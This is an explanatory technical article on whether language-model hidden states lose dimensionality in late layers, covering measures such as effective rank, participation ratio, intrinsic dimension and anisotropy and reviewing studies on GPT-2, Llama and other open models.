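# Late-layer dimensionality collapse in language models and what it hides from linear readouts

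## The final layers of a language model and how their geometry is measured

A language model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each piece of text it processes, and revises that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next piece. Late-layer dimensionality collapse is the hypothesis that vectors near the output vary along fewer directions than vectors in the middle of the network, or point in more similar directions, leaving much of the available space unused.

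The proposal matters in practice because researchers use directions in this space to detect concepts. A tool that detects harmful requests, for instance, may consist of one direction and a threshold. If the late layers shrink most directions, such tools could fail in the layers that determine what the model will write. Published measurements disagree on whether the shrinking happens, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured and which vectors they used.

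### From a token to a prediction

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the example prompt "Paris is the capital of". A tokeniser splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The GPT, Llama and Qwen families are decoder-only transformers, in which each token has its own vector. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector, in this case the vector for "of". An embedding table supplies the starting vector $h_0$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, this vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers.

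Each layer contains an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens such as "Paris" into the vector for "of", and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that for layer $\ell$ as a whole

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information a layer writes to it persists until a later layer deletes it, for example by writing its negative. A collapse near the output could therefore happen because late layers erase what earlier layers wrote, or because they add something so large that the older content, though intact, becomes a small share of the total. Most measures of dimension depend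 on shares of the total, so they give the same result in both cases.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\gamma$ holds one learned multiplier for each of them. Some older models, GPT-2 among them, use LayerNorm instead. The crucial difference, according to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), is that LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Under either rule, doubling the length of $h_L$ leaves the normalised vector practically unchanged. The direction of the final state determines the prediction and its length does not.

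The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying it by the normalised state gives each token $v$ a score, or logit, $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. For a prompt that should be completed with "France", an accurate model gives that token the highest probability.

"Late layers" means roughly the last fifth of a model's layers, which is six or seven in a 32-layer model. "Final layer" means the output of the last layer before normalisation, unless otherwise noted.

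### Four uses of a hidden state

A hidden state is the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer. The term "linear readout" covers four common methods that read or change this vector along fixed directions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of the text from the state $h$. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where the direction $w$ and offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving $h$ perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (often just AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give.

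An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people use the model and raises a flag when its score crosses a threshold. It computes the score the same way other probes do, but it has to work on any text it receives, including text unlike its training set.

Steering writes to the state. Billa's recipe, a standard one, takes the mean state over prompts whose answer is the target token, subtracts the mean over the other prompts, and adds the difference to the state at the same layer:

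$$d_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{target}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{non-target}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + d_\ell.$$

The remaining layers then compute on the altered state. Because of the final normalisation, the added vector's effect depends on its length relative to the state it joins, so a vector of fixed length affects a long state less than a short one. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) therefore scale the steering vectors in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* to the average length of the states.

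The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier state, $W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$, to show which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The directions it reads along are the rows of $W_U$. One known weakness is that the final normalisation has multipliers suited to the final layer, and the components of a state from layer 10, for example, may have quite different relative sizes.

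### Counting directions

To measure a layer's geometry, an analyst collects $N$ of its hidden states, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $X$, and usually subtracts their mean. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the centred states' covariance matrix are the variances along each principal direction. They are related to the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the centred matrix by $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/(N-1)$.

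The algebraic rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is of little use on real states because a trace of noise along a direction counts as much as the strongest signal. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) observes that round-off error alone can change the count. Treating very small singular values as zero requires an arbitrary threshold.

Effective rank removes the threshold. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, convert the singular values to shares, take the Shannon entropy of the shares, and exponentiate:

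$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when all the variation is along one direction, to the algebraic rank, when the variation is equal along every direction in use. RankMe uses the same formula with a tiny constant added to each share. Some researchers apply the formula to the eigenvalues instead, with $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$. Eigenvalues are the squares of singular values, and squaring increases the ratio between large and small values, so the two versions of "effective rank" can differ greatly on the same states.

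The participation ratio uses the eigenvalue shares too, but squares them again:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows using Jensen's inequality. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both because effective rank is sensitive to the long tail of small eigenvalues, while the participation ratio emphasises the dominant ones.

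Matrix entropy, the measure that Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, build on, ties these together. It starts from the matrix $K = XX^\top$ of dot products between states, whose non-zero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $X$, and has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i(K)}{\mathrm{tr}(K)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

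As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $\exp(S_\alpha)$ becomes the eigenvalue version of effective rank. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the participation ratio. (Both identities assume the same choice about centring.)

These measures can give very different values for the same states. If a cloud of states has ten equal eigenvalues, every measure gives 10. If one eigenvalue is 91 and the other nine are 1, the algebraic rank is still 10, but the other measures fall. The eigenvalue shares are 0.91 and nine times 0.01, and their squares add up to 0.829, so the participation ratio is $1/0.829$, or about 1.2. The entropy of the same shares is about 0.50, which gives an effective rank of about 1.65. The effective rank is about 5.8 if it is computed from the singular values, because the largest is only $\sqrt{91} \approx 9.5$ and the other nine are still 1.

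| Eigenvalues | Algebraic rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) | Share of top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Three equal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| One of 91, nine of 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.65 | 5.8 | 91% |

The last two rows show that two measures can disagree about whether dimensionality fell or rose, even when both are computed correctly. If a model's states have three equal eigenvalues at one layer, and one eigenvalue of 91 and nine of 1 at the next, the participation ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, which indicates a collapse. Effective rank, as Roy and Vetterli define it, rises from 3 to 5.8, which indicates an expansion.

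### Curved clouds and narrow cones

Rank counts the straight directions that a set of points spans, and intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set locally. A curve that winds through ten-dimensional space can have a rank of 10, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it.

Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbours. The method of Facco and colleagues, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), needs only each point's distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to the second nearest. If the density of points is roughly constant over that small region, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows a distribution that depends on the intrinsic dimension $m$ and on nothing else:

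$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = -\frac{\ln(1-F(\mu))}{\ln \mu}.$$

In practice, the dimension estimate is the slope of a line through the origin fitted to a plot of $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ for all points, as in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024). A simpler estimate uses only the median ratio, where $F$ equals one half and the formula reduces to $\ln 2/\ln\mu$, as in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). A median ratio of 2 gives a dimension of one, and 1.07 gives about ten. The ratio is close to 1 in high dimensions because the volume around a point grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

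The estimated dimension of a point cloud depends on the scale at which it is measured. At small scales, noise makes the cloud look high-dimensional, and at large scales its curvature distorts the estimate. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a generalised estimator that compares the distances from a point to its $2k$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours, and looks for a range of $k$ over which the estimate is stable.

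A low intrinsic dimension is weaker evidence of a problem for linear readouts than a low participation ratio. This is because a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can extend across hundreds of linear directions, and a linear probe can use any of them.

Anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, has two common measures. One is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of states,

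$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|},$$

which is near 0 for vectors that point every which way and near 1 for vectors in a narrow cone. The other, which *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) uses, is the share of variance along the top principal direction, $\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$. That is the last column of the table above.

### Choices that can reverse a conclusion

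Centring, or subtracting the mean state, is the easiest choice to overlook. The cloud with ten equal eigenvalues of 1 and a mean of zero has a participation ratio of 10 and an average cosine similarity of about 0. If we add the same vector, of length $\sqrt{90}$ along one of the ten directions, to every state, the uncentred spectrum has one value of 91 and nine of 1. The participation ratio then drops to 1.2, and the average cosine similarity rises to about 0.9. With centring, the participation ratio is still 10, because the shift does not change how the states differ from one another. The shift does not harm a probe either, since the offset $b$ absorbs it. It does affect the logit lens, because it lengthens every state before normalisation and adds its own pattern to the logits. Because centring can change the measurements this much, *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training*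 gives cosine similarity before and after centring. RankMe, as Garrido and colleagues define it, does not centre.

The choice of which vectors to sample matters at least as much. A within-prompt measurement uses the token vectors of one text, while an across-prompt measurement uses one vector from each of many texts. Skean and colleagues compute a "prompt entropy" over the tokens of a single prompt and a "dataset entropy" over many prompts, each represented by the mean of its token vectors. Cheng and colleagues take the last token of each of 10,000 sequences, because only that token has access to the whole text and only its state yields the next-token prediction. Tokens in one text could grow more alike across layers while different texts move apart, so the two measurements could trend in opposite directions. Their maximum values also differ, because rank can't exceed the number of vectors.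 Twenty tokens have a rank of at most 20, or 19 after centring, however wide the model is.

Even among across-prompt samples, the choice of token affects the measured geometry. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, use texts that all end in a full stop and compare the final tokens with the tokens fourth from the end, which vary from text to text. All the full stops have the same vector at the embedding, so the first sample starts with no spread and can only expand, while the second is already spread out because its tokens differ.

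The participation ratio also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If ten states lie along perpendicular axes and one is a hundred times as long as each of the others, their participation ratio without centring is about 1.002. Rescaling all ten to the same length raises it to 10. Real models produce such outliers, since the first token of a text often has a few extremely large coordinates. Haim and McNamee rescale each vector before computing the participation ratio to keep outliers from dominating it.

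The final normalisation has much the same effect. RMSNorm multiplies each state by a positive number and each coordinate by its entry in $\gamma$. Neither operation can change the algebraic rank if no entry of $\gamma$ is zero, and *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) states a "rank-neutrality theorem" for layer normalisation. Effective rank, participation ratio and cosine similarity can change, however. Measurements of the final layer may therefore differ before and after normalisation, and Miglani and colleagues insist that the two are separate measurements. They add that averaging a text's tokens and then normalising is not generally equivalent to normalising each token and then averaging.

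Many studies take their states from `hidden_states`, a list that the Hugging Face transformers library returns. Tsatsos checked the library's code for Llama and Qwen2 and found that every entry except the last is the raw residual stream, while the last is taken after the final RMSNorm. A curve computed directly from this list therefore switches from raw to normalized states at its last point, which is where one would look for a late collapse. Cheng and colleagues take their states from the same list, and their models include Llama.

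Some analysts also standardise each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation across the sample. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study of video and multimodal models, standardises for its covariance-based effective rank but not for RankMe, and reports the two separately. Tsatsos standardises before fitting a probe. Shrinking a single coordinate does not affect such a probe, but shrinking along a direction that mixes many coordinates can.

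### The claim under test

The worry about late layers combines three statements, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. States collapse late. Over the last fifth of the layers their dimension falls, or their directions converge, on a measure whose sample, centring and normalisation stay the same from layer to layer. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) asserts a version of this for models in training, with the layers nearest the output collapsing most.
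2. The collapse harms linear readouts. Miglani and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, which they go on to test: a late conversion of the state toward output-token directions might leave a linear probe with less access to other information.
3. The harm falls where the output is decided, meaning the layers and the token position at which a change to the state changes the prediction.

Geometry alone can support only the first statement. None of the measures above uses labels, and rotating the whole cloud leaves them all unchanged, so a value of 1.2 or 5.8 doesn't indicate which direction carries harmfulness or truth. Either concept might lie along the dominant direction and become easier to read as the other directions shrink.

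A probe that fails in a low-dimensional layer does not establish the second statement either. The model may have discarded the information, in which case a nonlinear classifier should fail as well. The information may have survived in a curved form that no single direction captures. Or it may still lie along a straight direction, but with so little variance that a probe with a penalty on large weights makes little use of it. Compression would explain only the last of these failures, and distinguishing it from the others requires an experiment that changes the variance without changing the information.

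How much the other statements matter in practice depends on the third. Someone building a monitor can use an earlier layer, and loses little if the property they want to detect, such as the harmfulness of a request, is already readable there. They lose more if the property belongs to the answer itself, such as whether the next token is false, and the model determines it only in its last few layers.

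## Cosine similarity in GPT-2: the first evidence of narrowing towards the output

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gave the first layer-by-layer evidence that states become more similar near the output, although its main aim was to measure how much the vector for a word such as "dog" changes from one sentence to another. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two occurrences of "dog" means little if any two words score 0.9, so Ethayarajh also measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words at each layer as a baseline.

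The study covered three models: ELMo, a two-layer recurrent network; BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads text in both directions; and GPT-2, a 12-layer decoder-only transformer. The text came from collections of short sentences in which the same words recur in different contexts. Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarity between their vectors at each layer, without first subtracting the mean vector.

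In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. The other models also tended to become more anisotropic with depth, although BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than its penultimate one. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more alike than words from different sentences, so the narrowing came from something all states shared, whatever the text.

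### Three coordinates out of 768

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

If one coordinate is very large and has the same sign in every state, its term alone can push the sum towards 1, whatever values the other coordinates take. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested for this by averaging each term separately over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table gives the average cosine similarity in some of GPT-2's layers and the share of it that comes from the three largest of the 768 terms.

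| GPT-2 layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Share from three coordinates | 64% | 67% | 72% | 74% | 67% | 79% | 81% | 97% |

Three coordinates produce nearly all of the similarity at layer 12. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five largest contributors and recomputed the similarity, it did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet. XLNet is the most extreme case. One coordinate of its final layer averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation below 1.

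The table also shows a different curve from Ethayarajh's. On Wikipedia text, the similarity falls until layer 8 instead of staying flat, and by layer 11 it has only returned to its layer 1 value. The case for a late narrowing in GPT-2 therefore rests mostly on layer 12, which may not be comparable with the other layers. Both studies used Hugging Face's library. If the library normalises GPT-2's last state, as it does for Llama and Qwen2, the jump from 0.64 to 0.89 includes any effect of the normalisation's learned multipliers on particular coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel cite work by Kovaleva and colleagues that attributes much of the outlier problem to those multipliers.

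Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the outlier coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions.

### What subtracting the mean does

An outlier coordinate with a large average value is one way for states to share a mean vector far from the origin, but the mean can also lie along many coordinates at once. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, divide the mean squared length of a layer's states, $Q$, into the squared length of the mean state, $M$, and the total variance around it, $V$:

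$$Q = M + V.$$

Two states drawn independently have an expected dot product of $M$, the squared length of the mean state. If the states have similar lengths, their average cosine similarity is therefore about $M/(M+V)$, where $V$ is their total variance. This ratio can rise because the variance shrinks, which would be a collapse, or because the mean grows. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that in GPT-2 both the ratio and the variance increase with depth. The states therefore move farther apart, and their cosine similarity rises only because $M$ grows proportionally faster than $V$.

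Two clouds of four states each show what centring can and cannot repair.

| States | Average cosine, raw | Average cosine, centred | Participation ratio, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (3, 0, −1) | 0.87 | −0.33 | 2.00 |
| (40, 1, 0), (40, −1, 0), (20, 0, 1), (20, 0, −1) | 0.998 | −0.33 | 1.02 |

Every point in the first cloud has 3 as its first coordinate, and this shift causes all of the high similarity. Subtracting the mean removes the shift and leaves four points spread evenly over a plane.

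In the second cloud the first coordinate is large and also varies. Centring turns its values into 10 and −10, which are still much larger than the other two coordinates, so the participation ratio is barely above 1. Yet the average cosine similarity is the same as for the first cloud. For $N$ centred states of equal length, the average is always $-1/(N-1)$, whatever the cloud's shape, because the states add up to zero. With thousands of states that is practically zero. An average cosine near zero after centring is therefore almost no evidence that the states fill the space.

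GPT-2's last layer resembles the second cloud. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance as well as large means. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation did help, and the late layers then agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The same step raises the second cloud's participation ratio from 1.02 to 3. A centred participation ratio would probably show a collapse at GPT-2's layer 12, even though the other coordinates still carry the information about word meaning.

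### Rare tokens or attention

One account of where the shared direction comes from starts with the training loss. If $w_v$ is token $v$'s row in the unembedding matrix and $h$ is the normalised final state, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = \left(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v\ \text{is the correct token}]\right)h,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to $v$. A very rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every training step moves its row a little in the direction of $-h$. As the states $h$ have a non-zero mean, the rows of all rare tokens drift the same way. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, trace this account to papers by Gao and by Biś and their co-authors. Its main support is Biś's finding that removing the average vector leaves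 the representations nearly isotropic.

That finding shows a common drift, but not that rare tokens cause it, so Godey and colleagues measured models without rare subword tokens. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as subword models. So were most of the vision transformers and several speech models, whose average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional vision networks, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

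Godey and colleagues attribute the high cosine similarity to self-attention. They passed random embeddings through an untrained transformer block, and the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. When they added a common vector to all the inputs, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. They then followed a BERT model through training, tracking its average query and key vectors. The dot products of queries and keys set the attention weights, and as attention sharpened, the two averages lined up in the same or opposite directions. They suggest that training rewards sharp attention and that drift, a shift shared by all the vectors, is an easy way to get it.

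"Inherent" is too strong, since two of their vision transformers, ViT and MiT, had low anisotropy throughout. The mechanism also doesn't predict a late rise in anisotropy, because attention in the BERT model they followed stayed sharper in the first layers than in the last. Neither account explains why GPT-2 should narrow so abruptly at the end, and neither does a third proposal, that the Adam optimiser causes the drift.

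### Llama, Qwen and other recent models

The rare-token account concerns the embedding tables, and in recent models the input tables are only mildly anisotropic. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computed the average cosine similarity between rows of the input table in six models. The average was between 0.01 and 0.13 in five of them, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.45 in the small SmolLM2-135M. Llama-3.2-1B uses the same table for input and output, so a strong push on rare tokens should be visible there, but its average is 0.13. These vectors have not yet passed through any layer, so the averages don't show how similar hidden states are. In some recent models, hidden states are far more alike.

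Whether the late rise persists in newer models depends on the model and on which states researchers compare. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied models built on Llama, comparing words sampled from sentences much as Ethayarajh did. Similarity jumped at the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and rose again towards the end, except in a variant with extra training to push different sentences apart.

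*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) instead compares the last tokens of different prompts and reports no late rise. Average cosine similarity stays at about 0.2 across the layers of a Llama and a Mistral model and at about 0.8 in Pythia. But the measurement leaves out the last layer, where most of GPT-2's increase occurred. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier one by Viswanathan and colleagues, who found that similarity rises through Llama's layers when the tokens come from the same prompt.

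In some of the newest models, cosine similarity is already so high well before the output that it can hardly rise any further. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3, on parallel sentences in ten languages. At the layer where each model's languages appeared to overlap most, the average cosine similarity between random states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, where the overlap peaks well before the output. The rise towards the output found in GPT-2 and some Llama models is therefore not a general property of transformers.

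### How many dimensions a narrow cone leaves

Holmström and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance at the same layers. The count was two in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model, although the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in both. Vectors in an equally narrow cone can therefore vary mainly along a few dimensions or along thousands.

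Even the count of two understates what a linear probe can use. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text, first on the leading components and then on the remaining directions. In the layers where variance was most concentrated, the leading components gave accuracy no better than chance, which is 10% with ten languages. The remaining directions held at most 2% of the variance but gave 96% to 99% accuracy. Language is easy to detect and these were mainly middle layers, so the result doesn't rule out a problem in the late layers. It does show that linear probes can read information from directions that account for very little of the variance.

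Anisotropy also doesn't seem to harm the models much. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the variant with the most similar states was generally the best at predicting properties of words. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent benefit from trying to force models towards isotropy during fine-tuning. The most aggressive method tested made a translation model's output embeddings almost perfectly isotropic, but the model's English-to-Romanian BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.2 to 22.9.

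High cosine similarity makes raw similarity scores nearly useless for comparing states, and a large shared component lengthens every state, which weakens a steering vector of fixed length. But cosine similarity describes where the cloud of states lies relative to the origin. The number of directions in which the states differ from one another can't be determined from the average angle.

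## Intrinsic dimension across the layers of five open models, and how it forms in training

Intrinsic dimension, unlike an average angle, measures how states differ from one another, at least within small neighbourhoods. Cheng and colleagues estimated it at every layer of five open models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, so depth and width can't explain differences in how intrinsic dimension changes across their layers.

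Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, books and research papers. They divided each set of 50,000 into five batches of 10,000. Each sequence contributes one vector per layer, the state of its last token. The sequences break off at arbitrary points, so the last token can be almost any word. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

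### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The estimator, GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), extends the two-neighbour method to more distant neighbours. If points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, reaching twice as many neighbours takes a radius about $2^{1/d}$ times as long, so the ratio of the two distances gives an estimate of $d$. For each layer, the procedure has four steps:

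1. For every state, find the distance $r_k$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and the distance $r_{2k}$ to its $2k$-th.
2. Compute the ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$.
3. Find the dimension $d$ that makes the 10,000 observed ratios most likely.
4. Repeat with other values of $k$, and look for a range in which the estimate stays nearly constant.

The third step uses the probability density of the ratio,

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-(kd+1)}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{k-1},$$

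where $B$ is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1. With $k=1$ the formula becomes $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$, the density for the two-neighbour method. It assumes an even density of points out to the $2k$-th neighbour, and the estimate treats the ratios of different states as independent.

The estimate usually levelled off near $k=32$, where it is based on the distances from each state to its 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours. Cheng and colleagues chose $k$ by eye, but used the same value at every layer for each combination of model and text collection, so differences between layers can't come from a change of scale. Halving or doubling $k$ barely altered the curves.

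### An early peak and a smaller late one

The intrinsic dimension is of order 10 in all five models, although the states have 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the first peak begins around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. OPT's first peak comes later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models have a second peak towards the end, which is usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse the second peak further.

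In these curves, the dimension drops mainly before the last fifth of the layers and rises again somewhere near the end, so they don't show a steady late collapse. The last point on a curve is hard to interpret because, in Llama, the last hidden state the library returns is normalised. Normalisation evens out the lengths of the vectors, which changes the Euclidean distances that GRIDE uses.

To test whether the main peak depends on meaningful text, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each collection and cut new sequences from them. Shuffling preserves how often each token occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. On the shuffled text, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, so the peak seems to come from something the models learn to do with coherent text.

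A lower dimension after the peak did not make the tested concepts harder to read. Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity reached their best accuracy around the peak and stayed near it through the later layers. Small nonlinear probes for grammar and sense, such as whether two adjacent words had been swapped, mostly showed the same pattern. But the probe that identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained lost accuracy while the dimension was rising and recovered after the peak, perhaps because a model about to predict a word needs information about particular words again.

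Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the correlation between the peak's onset and the average surprisal of the next token was 0.65. A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but that correlation was weaker ($-0.46$, $p = 0.09$). Because the 15 points come from only five models, these correlations are weak evidence about language models in general.

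### Choosing between four letters

Ordinary text leaves thousands of next tokens open, whereas a multiple-choice question leaves only a few. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave several models 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with answers labelled A to D. They applied GRIDE to the last token's state after the normalisation at the start of each layer, so their last measurement is of the state entering the final layer.

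In Llama-3-8B, the dimension rose from 2.5 near the input to a peak around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 when the prompt contained only the question, 16.5 when it also contained five worked examples, and 21 after fine-tuning on similar questions. The design of the prompts may explain some of the rise, but it doesn't explain the fall. Multiple-choice templates usually end with the same token, so the states being compared start out identical and can only spread apart.

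The states also regroup around the drop. With worked examples in the prompt, the states in the first half of the network form 60 to 70 clusters that roughly match the subjects. In layer 4, for instance, 75 of 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their questions from one subject. After layer 16 there are only 10 to 20 clusters, and they come to reflect the answer letter, most clearly in the fine-tuned model. The subject no longer determines which states lie close together, but a linear probe might still be able to read it, since a direction with little variance hardly affects distances.

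In the last layers, the dimension continues to decline gradually if the prompt includes worked examples, but rises again if it doesn't. Llama-2-7B, the least accurate model, has no clear peak in dimension, although its clusters change in the same two stages.

In a larger study, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) tested 28 open models on multiple-choice questions about grammar, news topics, sentiment, causes and general knowledge. They used three estimators to measure the intrinsic dimension of the last token's representations, both at the output of each layer's MLP and in the residual stream after the layer has added that output. The dimension of the MLP outputs clearly rises towards the middle of the network and then falls. In the residual stream, it changes more gradually.

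For linear readouts, the residual stream matters, not the updates that layers add to it. A layer can add an update that varies along three directions to a state that varies along thirty, and the sum may still vary along thirty. The dimension of the updates can therefore fall sharply while the state loses little or nothing.

Joshi and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the layer at which the correct answer comes to rank highest. On MMLU questions, accuracy always rose most steeply after the peak in the MLP outputs' dimension. They suggest that compression marks the point where a model settles on an answer, but stress that the evidence is correlational. Their arithmetic tests complicate this account because, in the larger Pythia models, accuracy began to rise just after the residual stream's dimension had reached a low, when it was increasing again.

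Adding worked examples lowered the dimension of the last layer's MLP output across the 28 models, but this final dimension predicted accuracy poorly. In the Llama family, lower dimension went with higher accuracy, but the strength of this correlation varied greatly between datasets, and it disappeared when Joshi and colleagues looked only at models that beat the baseline. Some of the correlation may therefore have come from the difference between models that could do the task and models that couldn't.

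### Which neighbours the estimate counts

Smaller models have a similar profile. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 token states per layer from Wikipedia passages. The two-neighbour estimate peaked at 19 to 22 in every model, although their vectors had 768 to 2,048 coordinates. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which averages over more neighbours, fell by 36% to 53%, from 23–30 at the peak to 11–17 at the final layer. The peak and final values don't show how much of that fall happens in the last fifth of the layers.

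Mabrok used tokens from every position in the passages, so a state's nearest neighbours could come from the same passage. In Cheng and colleagues' sample, the neighbours always come from other sequences. Both studies find a peak in the middle of the network, but they don't measure the same thing near the output.

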